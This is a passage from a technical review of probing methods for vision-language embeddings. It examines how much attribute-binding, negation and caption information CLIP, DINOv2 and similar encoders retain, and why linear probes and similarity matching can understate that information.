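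$$H(O)=\log_2(131\times 8{,}058{,}525{,}440)\approx 39.9\ \text{bits},\qquad H(F)=\log_2 131\approx 7.0\ \text{bits}$$

No classifier could have a separate output for every possible object code. Huang and colleagues instead trained a probe for each object in turn and gave it the correct answers for the earlier objects:

$$q(o\mid z)=\prod_{k}q(o_k\mid o_1,\dots,o_{k-1},z)$$

The sum of the probes' cross-entropies estimates $H(O\mid Z)$. Without the earlier answers, the quadratic probes' loss rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

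The vectors came from DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained without captions. Like many vision transformers, it has an extra summary token whose final vector represents the whole image. The linear probes used weighted sums of the numbers in that vector, the quadratic probes used products of pairs of them, and the deep probes had four layers of 1,024 units. A fourth kind of probe received the patch tokens instead. For each object, it learned attention weights over the patches, used them to average the patch tokens, and applied a quadratic rule to the result.

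| Probe | Input | Loss (bits) | Binding recovered | Estimate beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Summary token | 34.2 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | Summary token | 22.0 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep | Summary token | 20.6 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Attention | Patch tokens | 3.1 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The quadratic probe recovers three times as much binding information as the linear probe from the same summary-token vectors. Someone who ran only the linear probe would have concluded that the token contains almost none. Much of this information has a simple structure, since the loss was only 2.4 bits higher in a version where all red objects shared one set of weights and all squares another. As in the earlier two-sign example, the answer depends on products that a linear probe cannot compute.

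### Whether the summary token holds less than half

Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token encodes less than half of the binding information. A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on mutual information, so the deep probe shows only that the token holds at least 48.5% of this information. Their upper limit of half assumes, as they acknowledge, that the deep probe is close to the best possible decoder.

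Some of the evidence favours this assumption. The deep probes have about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic ones but recover only 1.4 bits more. Their losses on training and test images are also close, 19.9 and 20.6 bits, so they did not overfit much. But the training loss means that they left half the uncertainty unresolved even on images they had seen. All the probes had the same default learning rate, weight decay and 40 passes through the data, and nothing shows that these settings suit a deep network. The theorem that deep networks can approximate any function guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

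A more basic objection is that the images determine the object code, so the summary token contains all 39.9 bits if scenes with different objects never produce the same vector. Its 1,024 32-bit numbers can hold far more than that. As with the injectivity results discussed earlier, exact collisions between such scenes would be surprising. The claim is therefore probably false for mutual information, which the paper uses to define binding. It is much more plausible as a claim about usable information, namely that these probe families, trained on 39,200 images, recover less than half.

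The figures beyond features need even more care, because they are not bounds in either direction. Let $L_O$ and $L_F$ be the losses of the object and feature probes, and $D_O$ and $D_F$ the amounts by which they exceed the lowest possible losses. Then

$$\hat B^*=(H(O)-L_O)-(H(F)-L_F)=B^*-D_O+D_F$$

A poor object probe makes the estimate too low, and a poor feature probe makes it too high. For the linear object probe, Huang and colleagues used the quadratic feature probe's loss of 1.6 bits, which gives $39.9-34.2-7.0+1.6=0.3$ bits, or 0.8%. With the same object probe, the linear feature probe's loss of 4.4 bits would give 3.1 bits, or about 9%, and the deep feature probe's loss of 1.3 bits would give 0.0.

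A valid lower bound is available, because the vector cannot hold more than $H(F)=7.0$ bits about the features:

$$B^*\ \ge\ H(O)-L_O-H(F)$$

Ignoring sampling error, this lower bound is about 12.3 bits (37%) for the deep probe on the summary token and 29.8 bits (91%) for the attention probe on the patch tokens. For the linear probe, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Giving the object probe the feature code as an extra input would avoid subtracting one estimate from another and might give a tighter bound.

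### The CLIP figures

DINOv2 has no text encoder, so these results do not directly concern joint text-image embeddings. Huang and colleagues also tested the image encoders of two versions of CLIP, using the summary token and the average of the patch tokens. On a version of ColorShape with 7 colours and 7 shapes, they estimated the binding information beyond features at 47.7% for CLIP with 224-pixel images, 56.4% for CLIP with 336-pixel images and 41.8% for DINOv2. On CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes of solid objects, the figures were 68.1%, 68.5% and 61.0%. For colours in ordinary photographs they were 45.8%, 46.4% and 41.8%, though here the calculation of $H(O\mid F)$ assumes that objects occur independently.

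These estimates have the same weakness as the other differences between two losses. They also come from the average of the patch tokens, which is not part of the vector that CLIP compares with texts, so they do not measure how much binding remains in the shared space. But they make it hard to argue that CLIP's image encoder discards binding altogether. Huang and colleagues consider linear probes insufficient for testing binding, and note that studies reporting that CLIP does not reliably bind attributes to objects relied mainly on them.

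### A ladder of probes

When a probe fails, it makes sense to try progressively stronger ones on the same vectors, labels and data split. Starting with the simplest shows how complex a probe must be to decode the property.

| Rung | Probe | What it suggests if the score first rises here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, retrained on standardised vectors until it converges | The original failure came from scale or fitting |
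| 2 | Quadratic probe | The property depends on products of pairs of coordinates |
| 3 | One hidden layer, first with about 10 units, then 50 and 250 | The property has another nonlinear form, simple if 10 units are enough |
| 4 | Deep network | The information is present but hard to extract, or the smaller probes were badly trained |

Standardising replaces each coordinate $h_j$ with $(h_j-\mu_j)/\sigma_j$, where the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ come from the training set only. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* points out that this does not change whether a concept is linearly separable, because any linear probe on the new vectors is equivalent to one on the old vectors with weights divided by $\sigma_j$ and adjusted constants. So if standardising changes the score much, the earlier score partly reflected how the probe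 was trained or regularised. Quadratic probes need a second round of scaling, because multiplying coordinates magnifies differences in scale. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026), which applied probes to the weights of neural networks, gained 2.8 percentage points on average by standardising features of different orders before combining them. A full quadratic probe on a 768-dimensional vector has 295,296 distinct products per class, so in practice one restricts the weight matrix to a low rank.

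Regularisation penalises large weights, and its strength should be chosen on validation data separately for each rung. This takes little compute for linear probes. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022) tried 45 strengths between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{5}$, starting each fit from the previous solution. The range should be wide. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of brain recordings, all 840 fits converged, but 45 of the 120 selected probes had the strongest or weakest regularisation tried, so a better value may have lain outside the range.

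Probes trained by gradient descent also need a search over learning rates. *DINOv2* (2023) tried 13 rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 for its linear probes. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues used the lowest of these rates for ObjectCategories, though with a different optimiser. *DINOv2* reports the best validation accuracy, which is slightly optimistic because it is the highest of many attempts. Scoring the chosen probe on a separate test set avoids this bias.

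Each classifier also needs controls with the same architecture and regularisation. One control gives all the examples in a recurring group the same random label, to show how much of the real score could come from recognising the group. Another shuffles the labels completely and scores the probe on its training set, to show how much it can memorise. If a deep network cannot fit even a few hundred shuffled labels with regularisation turned off, its failure on the real task may well be a failure of optimisation. If it fits them easily but stays at the baseline on new examples of the real task, lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation, and the main candidates are the text encoder, the image encoder and the way their vectors were merged.

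## Separating the text part, the image part and the way they are merged

A dual encoder produces a text vector $t$ and an image vector $v$, which the researcher then merges. If a probe fails on the merged embedding, the researcher can run the same probe on $t$, on $v$, on their average $(t+v)/2$ and on their concatenation $[t;v]$ to find out whether the problem lies in the text vector, the image vector or the merging. The researcher keeps the labels and the data split the same and tunes the regularisation separately for each input. Models that run text and image through a single transformer do not allow this comparison.

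### Reading the four scores

The concatenation $[t;v]$ is the natural reference point. A linear probe on it can match any linear probe on one half alone by giving the other half zero weights, and any linear probe on the average by giving each half that probe's weights divided by two. Its lowest achievable loss is therefore never higher than that of the other three. If it does clearly worse than the text vector alone on new examples, the cause is overfitting or poor training, not missing information.

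Averaging the text and image vectors can lose information that concatenating them keeps. If the text vector records a property as $+x$ in some coordinate and the image vector records it as $-x$, the average is zero. More often, the image vector just adds noise. Suppose one coordinate of the text vector averages 1 for one label and −1 for the other, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A probe on that coordinate is right 84% of the time. If the same coordinate of the image vector holds only independent noise of the same size, averaging multiplies the noise relative to the signal by $\sqrt2$, and accuracy falls to 76%. A probe on the concatenated vectors can still reach 84%.

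| Text | Image | Average | Concatenation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | High | The text vector holds the property and merging does no harm |
| High | Low | Low | High | Averaging cancels the text signal or drowns it in variation from the image |
| High | Low | Low | Low | The probe on the concatenation has overfitted or is badly trained |
| Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Text and image hold different clues |
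| Low | Low | Low | Low | Neither vector holds the property in a form this probe can read, or the property lies in the relation between them |

The first three rows also apply with text and image swapped. The fourth row resembles what Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues found for VSE++ on ObjectCategories. A probe with a hidden layer scored 0.862 on the text vector, 0.753 on the image vector, 0.862 on their average and 0.911 on their concatenation.

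### Detecting altered captions

Their third task, SemanticCongruence, asks whether someone has altered the caption. A parser finds the grammatical head of the caption, usually the main noun or verb. A program then replaces it with a word from the same broad category in the dictionary WordNet, inflected to fit. The program makes ten versions this way and keeps the one that BERT, used as a language model, scores as most probable. In one caption a boy holding an umbrella became a "fry", and in another some bananas were "grassed up in boxes". Each caption had a 50% chance of being replaced by its altered version, and the majority baseline was 0.502.

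| Input | VSE++, hidden layer | VSE++, linear | VSE-C, hidden layer | VSE-C, linear | HAL, hidden layer | HAL, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.739 | 0.710 | 0.763 | 0.756 | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| Image | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.504 | 0.533 | 0.510 |
| Average | 0.707 | 0.662 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.712 | 0.702 |
| Concatenation | 0.743 | 0.713 | 0.776 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.730 |

A random draw decided whether to alter the caption, so the image alone contains no information about the label, which explains the image scores. This is a rare case in which we know from the design that the information is absent. HAL's score of 0.533 is therefore a little odd. If the draws were separate for all 5,000 test pairs, the score would be more than four standard errors above chance, which would suggest a leak in the data. If the five captions of an image were altered together, it would be about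 two standard errors above chance.

Averaging lowered the score in all six columns, by 0.018 to 0.048, as expected if the image contributes only noise. The noise calculation above predicts that averaging would lower VSE++'s linear score from 0.710 to 0.65, and it fell to 0.662. The agreement may be partly luck, since a real probe uses many coordinates.

When the probe had a hidden layer, concatenating the image vector improved VSE++'s score by only 0.004. (The study's results table gives this improvement as 0.040, which does not match its own scores.) Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues think the altered captions can be recognised from language alone. The examples support this, since "grassed up in boxes" is clearly wrong even without the image. The image could still help with captions that are plausible but false, but only if the probe compares the text and image vectors, which a linear probe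 cannot do.

BERT's caption vectors gave the highest score, 0.816 with a probe that had a hidden layer, but BERT was also used to choose the altered captions, and a footnote calls its result "somewhat self-referential". This could bias the score in either direction. The altered captions were the ones BERT rated most natural, which should make them hard for it to detect, but its vectors may also carry traces of those ratings that a probe can learn. GPT-2, which was not used in the selection, scored 0.792, above all the dual encoders, so the advantage of language models with this probe does not depend on BERT. With linear probes, however, VSE-C scored higher than GPT-2 (0.756 versus 0.718).

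A fairer test of comparison would use captions that all sound natural. *NewsCLIPpings* (2021) pairs real news captions with plausible photographs from elsewhere, so that neither the caption nor the photograph alone reveals the mismatch. People averaged 66% on it. Because CLIP helped to select the mismatched photographs, its scores on this dataset are circular in the same way as BERT's on SemanticCongruence.

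### Why a linear probe cannot compare text and image

For two classes, a linear probe on the concatenation computes the score

$$s=w_t\cdot t+w_v\cdot v+c$$

which is a text score plus an image score plus a constant. On the average it computes the same thing with $w_t=w_v$. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call such models multimodally additive. An additive model gives the image the same number of points whatever the caption says.

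Suppose captions and photographs each fall into $K$ categories, such as dogs, buses and pizzas, and the probe must decide whether a pair matches. In a balanced design, matched pairs cover the $K$ categories equally and mismatched pairs cover the $K(K-1)$ combinations equally, using the same captions and photographs. Let $f_i$ be the average text score of captions in category $i$ and $g_j$ the average image score of photographs in category $j$. The average score of the matched pairs is

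$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(f_i+g_i)+c=\bar f+\bar g+c$$

where $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ are the averages over all categories. Among the mismatched pairs, each caption category and each photograph category occurs $K-1$ times. By symmetry, their average score is therefore also $\bar f+\bar g+c$. Call this common value $m$.

The loss is $\log_2(1+e^{-s})$ for a matched pair and $\log_2(1+e^{s})$ for a mismatched one. Both are convex functions of $s$, so replacing every score by the average cannot raise the expected loss. If a share $\pi$ of the pairs match, then

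$$L\ \ge\ \pi\log_2(1+e^{-m})+(1-\pi)\log_2(1+e^{m})\ \ge\ H(Y)$$

The middle expression is the loss of a probe that gives every pair the same probability, and this loss cannot be lower than the entropy of the label. The linearly usable information about agreement is therefore zero for both the concatenation and the average, however good the two encoders are. The earlier example with two signs is the case $K=2$.

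As with the two signs, an additive rule can still be right 75% of the time if matched and mismatched pairs are equally common. One such rule numbers the categories from 1 to $K$, gives a text in category $i$ the score $i$ and an image in category $j$ the score $-j$, and calls the pair matched if $i\ge j$. It gets every matched pair right and half of the mismatched ones, and no additive rule does better. A linear probe can therefore score somewhat above 50% without comparing the text with the image.

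Hessel and Lee tested the limit on artificial data. They drew pairs of random vectors with 100 numbers each and labelled each pair by the sign of its dot product. They then projected one vector to 2,000 numbers and the other to 1,000, to stand in for two modalities. A linear model scored 52.8% on the test set, within sampling error of chance. A polynomial classifier scored 99.6% and a small neural network 99.0%.

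### Bilinear probes

A bilinear probe multiplies the two vectors together instead of adding their scores:

$$s=t^{\top}Mv+c=\sum_{a,b}M_{ab}\,t_a v_b+c$$

Suppose each category has a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. For text category $i$ and image category $j$, the product $t^\top Mv$ is then the entry $M_{ij}$. If $M$ has 5 on the diagonal and −5 everywhere else, and $c=0$, every matched pair scores 5 and every mismatched pair scores −5. The loss is 0.01 bits, the same as for the two signs once the probe had their product. Real category vectors look different, but some matrix $M$ gives the same scores if the $K$ text vectors are linearly independent and the $K$ image vectors are too.

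For two vectors of 1,024 numbers each, $M$ has about 1.05 million weights. Writing $M$ as $PQ^{\top}$, where $P$ and $Q$ have 16 columns each, reduces the number of weights to 32,768. CLIP's similarity is a bilinear score in which $M$ is fixed as the identity matrix.

The average can hold information about agreement too, in a form that a linear probe cannot read. If $t$ and $v$ both have norm 1, then

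$$\left\|\frac{t+v}{2}\right\|^2=\frac{1+t\cdot v}{2}$$

so the length of the averaged vector reveals the cosine similarity exactly. Rescaling the average to norm 1, a common step before storing embeddings, erases this clue.

The Hateful Memes dataset includes harmless variants of hateful memes that differ only in the image or only in the text, so a good classifier has to consider both. *Hate-CLIPper* (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) trained small classifiers on learned projections of frozen CLIP image and text vectors. With one hidden layer, concatenating the two projections gave an AUC of 79.9%, using all pairwise products gave 85.1%, and using only the products of matching coordinates gave 85.5%. With three hidden layers, concatenation rose to 83.7%, compared with 85.8% for the matching coordinates. Hidden layers can evidently learn some of the interaction between image and text, but supplying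 the products helps even with three layers.

In *GatedCLIP*, Guo, Zhang and Zeng (2026) trained a single linear layer on the average of frozen CLIP vectors and got an AUC of 0.49 on the dataset's 500 validation memes. They concluded that simple averaging was insufficient, but they did not try the same layer on the text vector, the image vector or the concatenation. Their improved model, which had an AUC of 0.66, also averages, but with learned projections and adjustable weights. The low score could come from averaging, the additive limit or poor training. Kumar and Nandakumar got an AUC of 0.77 on the same 500 memes by using one hidden layer on concatenated vectors from a larger CLIP.

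When a stronger probe does succeed on a merged embedding, it may still have used only a text score plus an image score. Even a bilinear probe can do so. If the image vectors share a common component $\bar v$, then $t^\top M\bar v$ is a score for the text alone. Hessel and Lee's method, called EMAP, replaces each output $F(t_i,v_i)$ of a trained model with its additive part:

$$\hat F(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_{j}F(t_i,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_{j}F(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k}F(t_j,v_k)$$

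The first term is the average output for this text with every image, and the second is the average for this image with every text. If accuracy holds up after the replacement, the model did not need to compare the text with the image. On the artificial data, the accuracy of the two successful models fell to 49.4% and 53.8%. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images balanced to require both text and image, a large transformer's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. On most of seven social-media tasks without such balancing, performance barely changed. The method needs $N^2$ evaluations, which is 25 million for the 5,000 pairs of SemanticCongruence, but this takes little compute for a small probe.

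### What one part adds to the other

Researchers often compare two embeddings by subtracting one probe score from the other, but the difference can hide what one embedding adds to the other. On ObjectCategories, for example, HAL's image vectors scored 0.027 below its caption vectors when the probe had a hidden layer. That gap does not show whether the image vectors hold information that the caption vectors lack.

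Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues developed for language models, answers that question. For a baseline $B$ and a representation $R$, it takes the difference between two probes that both see the baseline:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;R])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0])$$

Here Perf is any measure of performance, and the zeros replace the missing representation. With the text vector as the baseline and the image vector as $R$, the result is the score on the concatenation minus the score on the text alone. For HAL on ObjectCategories, adding the image raises the text-only score by $0.903-0.826=0.077$, and adding the text raises the image-only score by 0.104. For VSE++ on SemanticCongruence, the gains are 0.004 from adding the image and 0.241 from adding the text.

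If Perf is the negative cross-entropy in bits, the difference estimates the conditional usable information

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R)$$

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to compare the two contextual layers of ELMo, with the model's context-free word vectors as the baseline. Subtracting scores suggested that the first layer held 0.20 bits more about parts of speech than the word vectors, and the second layer 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits. The second layer had lost mostly information that the word vectors already provided, and subtraction lowered its score for that loss.

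The result still depends on the probe family. In the two-sign example, the image sign adds 1 bit to the text sign for a bilinear probe and 0 for a linear one. A badly trained baseline probe also inflates the measured contribution of the other part. HAL's linear scores on ObjectCategories imply that the image adds 0.201 to the text, but much of that may reflect the suspiciously low score of 0.648 on the text. A negative result, such as the −0.007 for HAL's linear probe on SemanticCongruence, can only come from training or sampling error.

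### Reconstructing captions from text vectors

To find out what a text vector loses, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tried to recover whole captions from single text vectors. They passed each vector through a linear layer to T5-large, a pretrained language model, which they trained as a decoder on the captions of about three million web images. They tested it on 18,100 invented prompts, from "a cat" to descriptions of two objects with attributes and relations, and counted only exact reconstructions as correct.

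| Text encoder | Size of vector | Exact reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller version | 512 | 13.2% |
| CLIP, larger version | 768 | 28.5% |
| SBERT (text only) | 768 | 41.6% |
| T5 encoder trained for reconstruction | 1,024 | 92.9% |

These averages leave out negations and prompts with numbers, where scores were even lower. The vision-language models' encoders averaged 13.0% on negations and 5.1% on numbers. They averaged 34% on prompts where word order matters little, such as "a cat and a dog", and 15.8% where it matters more.

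To test whether this affects matching, Kamath and colleagues collected 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word, such as "before" instead of "after". When the decoder reconstructed at least one of the two captions incorrectly, the larger CLIP failed to choose the right image for both captions in 96% of cases, and failed to choose the right caption for both images in 83%. When the decoder reconstructed both captions correctly, the failure rates were 59% and 47%. They concluded that a property must be recoverable from the text vector for a model to match it with images, but that this is not enough.

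### Whether a failed reconstruction shows a loss

The decoder is a probe, so a reconstruction may fail because of the decoder. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one probe and that what T5 has learned about language may influence the output. The 92.9% result is a useful positive control because it shows that the set-up can recover these prompts from a suitable vector. But that encoder, unlike CLIP's, had been trained to produce vectors that a T5 model can decode.

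Some of the failures are hard to attribute to the vectors. With the smaller CLIP, the decoder reconstructed 3.0% of prompts that named a single object and 38.2% of those that added an adjective. It is very unlikely that the vector for "an orange cat" encodes the cat but the vector for "a cat" does not. Kamath and colleagues report that the decoder tended to invent details for the simplest prompts, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". A decoder trained on longer web captions might well do this. Exact matching also counts a reconstruction such as "three of shrimp" for "three shrimps" as a complete failure, though the number and the animal are correct.

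*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) shows how much depends on the decoder. When given embeddings of 32-token passages from GTR, a text-only encoder, a decoder that guessed the text in one go recovered none of the passages exactly. The paper's method, Vec2Text, embeds its guess, compares the result with the target vector, corrects the text and repeats. After 50 rounds it recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and 92.0% when it also kept several candidates at each round. Someone who tried only the first decoder could have reported that the exact wording was lost. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) closely reproduced the scores for a single correction. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, was 49.4, compared with 50.7 in the original paper.

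Embedding the reconstruction also shows whether an error comes from the decoder or the encoder. The original caption has a cosine similarity of 1 with its own vector, so if a wrong reconstruction's similarity to that vector is clearly below 1, the encoder distinguishes the two texts and the decoder has failed to find the better one. If the similarity is 1 up to rounding, the encoder gives both texts vectors that point in the same direction. One can test a specific distinction without a decoder, for example by embedding "a cat chasing a dog" and "a dog chasing a cat" and comparing the vectors.

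By this test, the available results for CLIP do not establish a loss. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) searched directly for texts whose vectors matched those of given captions. For the larger CLIP, the texts it found contained 34.4% of the original words, but their similarity to the target was only 0.89. The original captions would have matched exactly, so the search had stopped well before reaching the best match. With a text encoder trained to resist small changes to its input, the similarity rose to 0.95 and the share of recovered words to 46.4%.

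Simpler probes have since found information that the T5 decoder often failed to reproduce. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used linear probes to identify almost perfectly which attribute belongs to which object from CLIP's text vectors. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) had a language model negate 4,000 captions and trained linear classifiers to tell the originals from the negated versions. The classifiers were at least 99% accurate at the fourth layer of the text encoder in three versions of CLIP. However, that is a hidden layer, not the final vector, and detecting that a caption contains a negation is easier than recovering what it negates.

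Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, looked at the final text vector. CLIP ranked images almost identically for "a X" and "no X", with a rank correlation of 0.94. To look for a trace of the negation, they split the vector for a negated query into the part that points along the vector for "a X" and a remainder $t_\perp$, and then amplified the remainder:

$$t_\lambda=t_{\text{span}}+\lambda\,t_\perp$$

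With $\lambda=1$ (ordinary CLIP), images without the object outscored images with it only 12% of the time. With a large $\lambda$, this rose to about 66%. Only the text vector had changed, so the original must have contained some information about the negation, though too weak to affect the ordinary ranking. For "neither A nor B", the remainder pointed the wrong way, and amplifying it did not help.

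Kamath and colleagues' result supports only a claim about usable information. With the same decoder and training captions, SBERT's vectors were easier to turn back into text than those of a CLIP model with equally long vectors. Kamath and colleagues suggested training text encoders to make reconstruction easier. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) does this by adding a loss that measures how well a frozen decoder can produce alternative captions of the same image. An improvement from such training would not show that the original vectors lacked the information, because the loss also falls when an encoder makes existing information easier to decode.

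## Information within each modality that matching across them misses

CLIP's handling of attributes is the best-studied case in which researchers mistook a matching failure for missing information. Probes have recovered which attribute goes with which object from CLIP's text vectors and from its image vectors separately. Yet CLIP often fails to match an image to the right caption when the wrong caption differs only in these pairings. Researchers had earlier concluded from such failures that CLIP treats a caption as a bag of words, an unordered set.

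### A failed matching test

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, gave models a photograph and two captions that used the same words in different orders. For example, one caption might describe a crouched cat and an open door, and the other an open cat and a crouched door. In 28,748 cases, CLIP chose the right caption 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. BLIP, another model, reached 88%, so the task is solvable. Models also found the photograph for a caption almost as well when the caption's words were shuffled. The researchers inferred that training on ordinary image-text pairs does little to make a model learn word order. They also made the stronger claim that models "fail to represent" the difference between such captions, and suggested that the problem may be "CLIP's inability to encode order".

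The matching test cannot support this second claim. Let $u$ be the image vector, $t$ the vector of the correct caption and $t'$ that of the swapped one, all with norm 1. CLIP chooses correctly when the margin

$$M=u\cdot t-u\cdot t'=u\cdot(t-t')$$

is positive. The margin is zero if the text encoder gives both captions the same vector. It is also zero if the two vectors differ in a direction at right angles to $u$, and then both encoders may have recorded the pairing in directions that do not correspond.

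### Probing text and images separately

Koishigarina and colleagues separated these cases by probing each modality alone. For each kind of object, they trained one linear probe on image vectors and another on text vectors to predict the object's colour or texture. Given "red cube and blue sphere", the probe for cubes should output "red".

The experiments used three sets of computer-generated scenes, with two objects in each scene. Their version of CLEVR has three shapes in eight colours, which makes 192 combinations. PUG:SPAR shows pairs of animals, but an animal's position reveals its colour or texture, since blue animals are always on the left and red ones on the right. PUG:SPARE was built for these experiments to remove this shortcut, and has 12 animals in eight colours, with 3,696 combinations.

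| Scenes | Matching with CLIP | Guessing the pairing | Image probe | Text probe | Matching with a learned matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The column "Guessing the pairing" gives the fair baseline for the probes, which is the expected accuracy of a decoder that knows which colours and objects occur but has to guess which belong together. On CLEVR it is 0.56 rather than 0.5 because the two objects have the same colour in one combination out of eight. Koishigarina and colleagues compare their CLEVR probes with 0.12, the chance of guessing one of eight colours, which makes the results look more impressive than they are. But the probes also far exceed the stricter baseline. Probes on two smaller versions of CLIP had similar accuracies, 0.90 to 0.98 for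 images and 0.98 or 0.99 for text.

The test sets contain only two-object combinations that do not occur in training. If "brown cube and blue sphere" is in the training set, "brown cube and red cylinder" may be in the test set, so the probe has seen brown cubes but not alongside a red cylinder. This rules out memorising whole scenes, but it leaves few test combinations on CLEVR, about 13 for each probe and 19 for the matching test. With only 19, the standard error of the matching score could be as high as 0.11, so 0.58 is compatible with chance. PUG:SPARE has about 370 test combinations, which makes its results more reliable.

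Image vectors become harder to read as scenes contain more objects. On CLEVR, going from two to ten objects lowered accuracy from about 0.9 to about 0.6 for images, while accuracy for text stayed above 0.8. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, since a scene can contain several cubes and an answer counts only if it gives all their colours. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that text does better because each object has its own words, whereas objects in a crowded image overlap.

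A visual search test used even more crowded images. Each image showed green spheres and red cubes, half of the images also contained one red sphere, and a linear probe had to detect it. Accuracy stayed above 0.80 with up to 35 objects, while an untrained encoder and CLIP's own matching remained at chance. Koishigarina and colleagues take this as evidence of binding, because the red sphere shares its colour with some objects and its shape with others. However, a linear probe could also succeed without binding if the vector held exact totals for each colour and shape. The number of red objects equals the number of cubes unless the red sphere is present, so the probe could detect the sphere by subtracting one total from the other. It seems unlikely that CLIP's vectors hold such exact totals for 35 objects, but the experiment does not rule it out.

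### Encoders with no reason to bind

A high probe score might reveal little about CLIP if almost any encoder would produce one. To test this, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders with CLIP's architecture from scratch to identify only which colours occur in a CLEVR scene, a task that does not reward linking a colour to a shape. Linear probes for each object's colour still scored 0.66 on these encoders' image vectors and 0.85 on their text vectors.

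They conclude from CLIP's scores of 0.96 and 1.00 that encoders without binding lack the structure CLIP has, but the comparison supports only a difference of degree. Both control scores are above 0.56, so these encoders kept some information about the pairing even though their task did not need it. Training an encoder to ignore a property does not erase it. For text, this leftover information accounts for most of the gap between chance and a perfect score.

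### Aligning the two modalities with one matrix

If both encoders record the pairing but in different directions, a fixed change of directions should repair the matching. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied each text vector by a learned matrix $A$ before comparing it with the image:

$$s=u^{\top}A\,t$$

This is a bilinear probe on the two vectors. For vectors of 768 numbers, the matrix $A$ has 589,824 weights, while the whole model has about 428 million. Training started from the identity matrix, which gives ordinary CLIP, and included captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy on CLEVR rose from 0.58 to 0.95, and the correct caption ranked first among all captions in the dataset for 93% of images, up from 36%.

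Before alignment, the cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes was between 0.09 and 0.20 on the three datasets, so the two encoders had stored the same pairings along largely unrelated directions. Alignment with the matrix raised the similarity to between 0.65 and 0.78.

For simple scenes, CLIP's text vectors must already have held the information that the improved matching used, because a linear map cannot add information to a vector. The results on photographs are weaker. On the attribute test of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a matrix trained on MS-COCO raised the accuracy of a smaller CLIP from 0.63 to 0.69. Retraining all of CLIP's weights with altered captions gave 0.71, so the matrix achieved most of that gain without changing the encoders, but both scores are far below BLIP's 0.88. The matrix also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, where the captions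 name a single object, from 0.56 to 0.46.

### Scenes as sums of object vectors

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied how CLIP stores the pairings. They found that the vector of a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of two object vectors, $f\approx u_1+u_2$. To estimate the vector of a red cube, for example, they averaged the vectors of all scenes that contain one. When they computed a separate average for each position, these sums explained 92% of the variance in CLIP's text vectors and 84% in its vectors for images from PUG:SPARE.

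A sum can preserve the pairing only if an object vector is more than a colour vector plus a shape vector. Write the vector of an object with colour $a$ and shape $o$ as

$$u_{a,o}=p_a+q_o+e_{a,o}$$

where $p_a$ depends only on the colour, $q_o$ only on the shape and $e_{a,o}$ on the particular pair. If a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere has the vector $f$, and the scene with the colours swapped has the vector $f'$, then

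$$f-f'=e_{\text{red,cube}}+e_{\text{blue,sphere}}-e_{\text{blue,cube}}-e_{\text{red,sphere}}$$

The colour and shape vectors cancel, so only the pair terms distinguish the two scenes, and these terms account for a small share of the variance. Sums of single-concept vectors, such as one for "red" and one for "cube", explained 84% of the variance for text and 71% for images. The pair terms added about 8 percentage points for text and 13 for images.

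Uselis and colleagues also edited the sums by subtracting one object's vector from a CLEVR scene's embedding and adding another's. The nearest real scene was almost always the intended one, but the success rate fell to 38% when the two objects in the scene shared a colour or shape.

To find out what the probes rely on, they subtracted parts of the vectors and trained new probes on what remained. The table shows the share of scenes in which the probe scored every object present above every object absent. Guessing would almost always fail this test.

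| Subtracted from the scene vector | Untrained text encoder | CLIP text | Untrained image encoder | CLIP image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Single-concept vectors | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Vectors of the objects present | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
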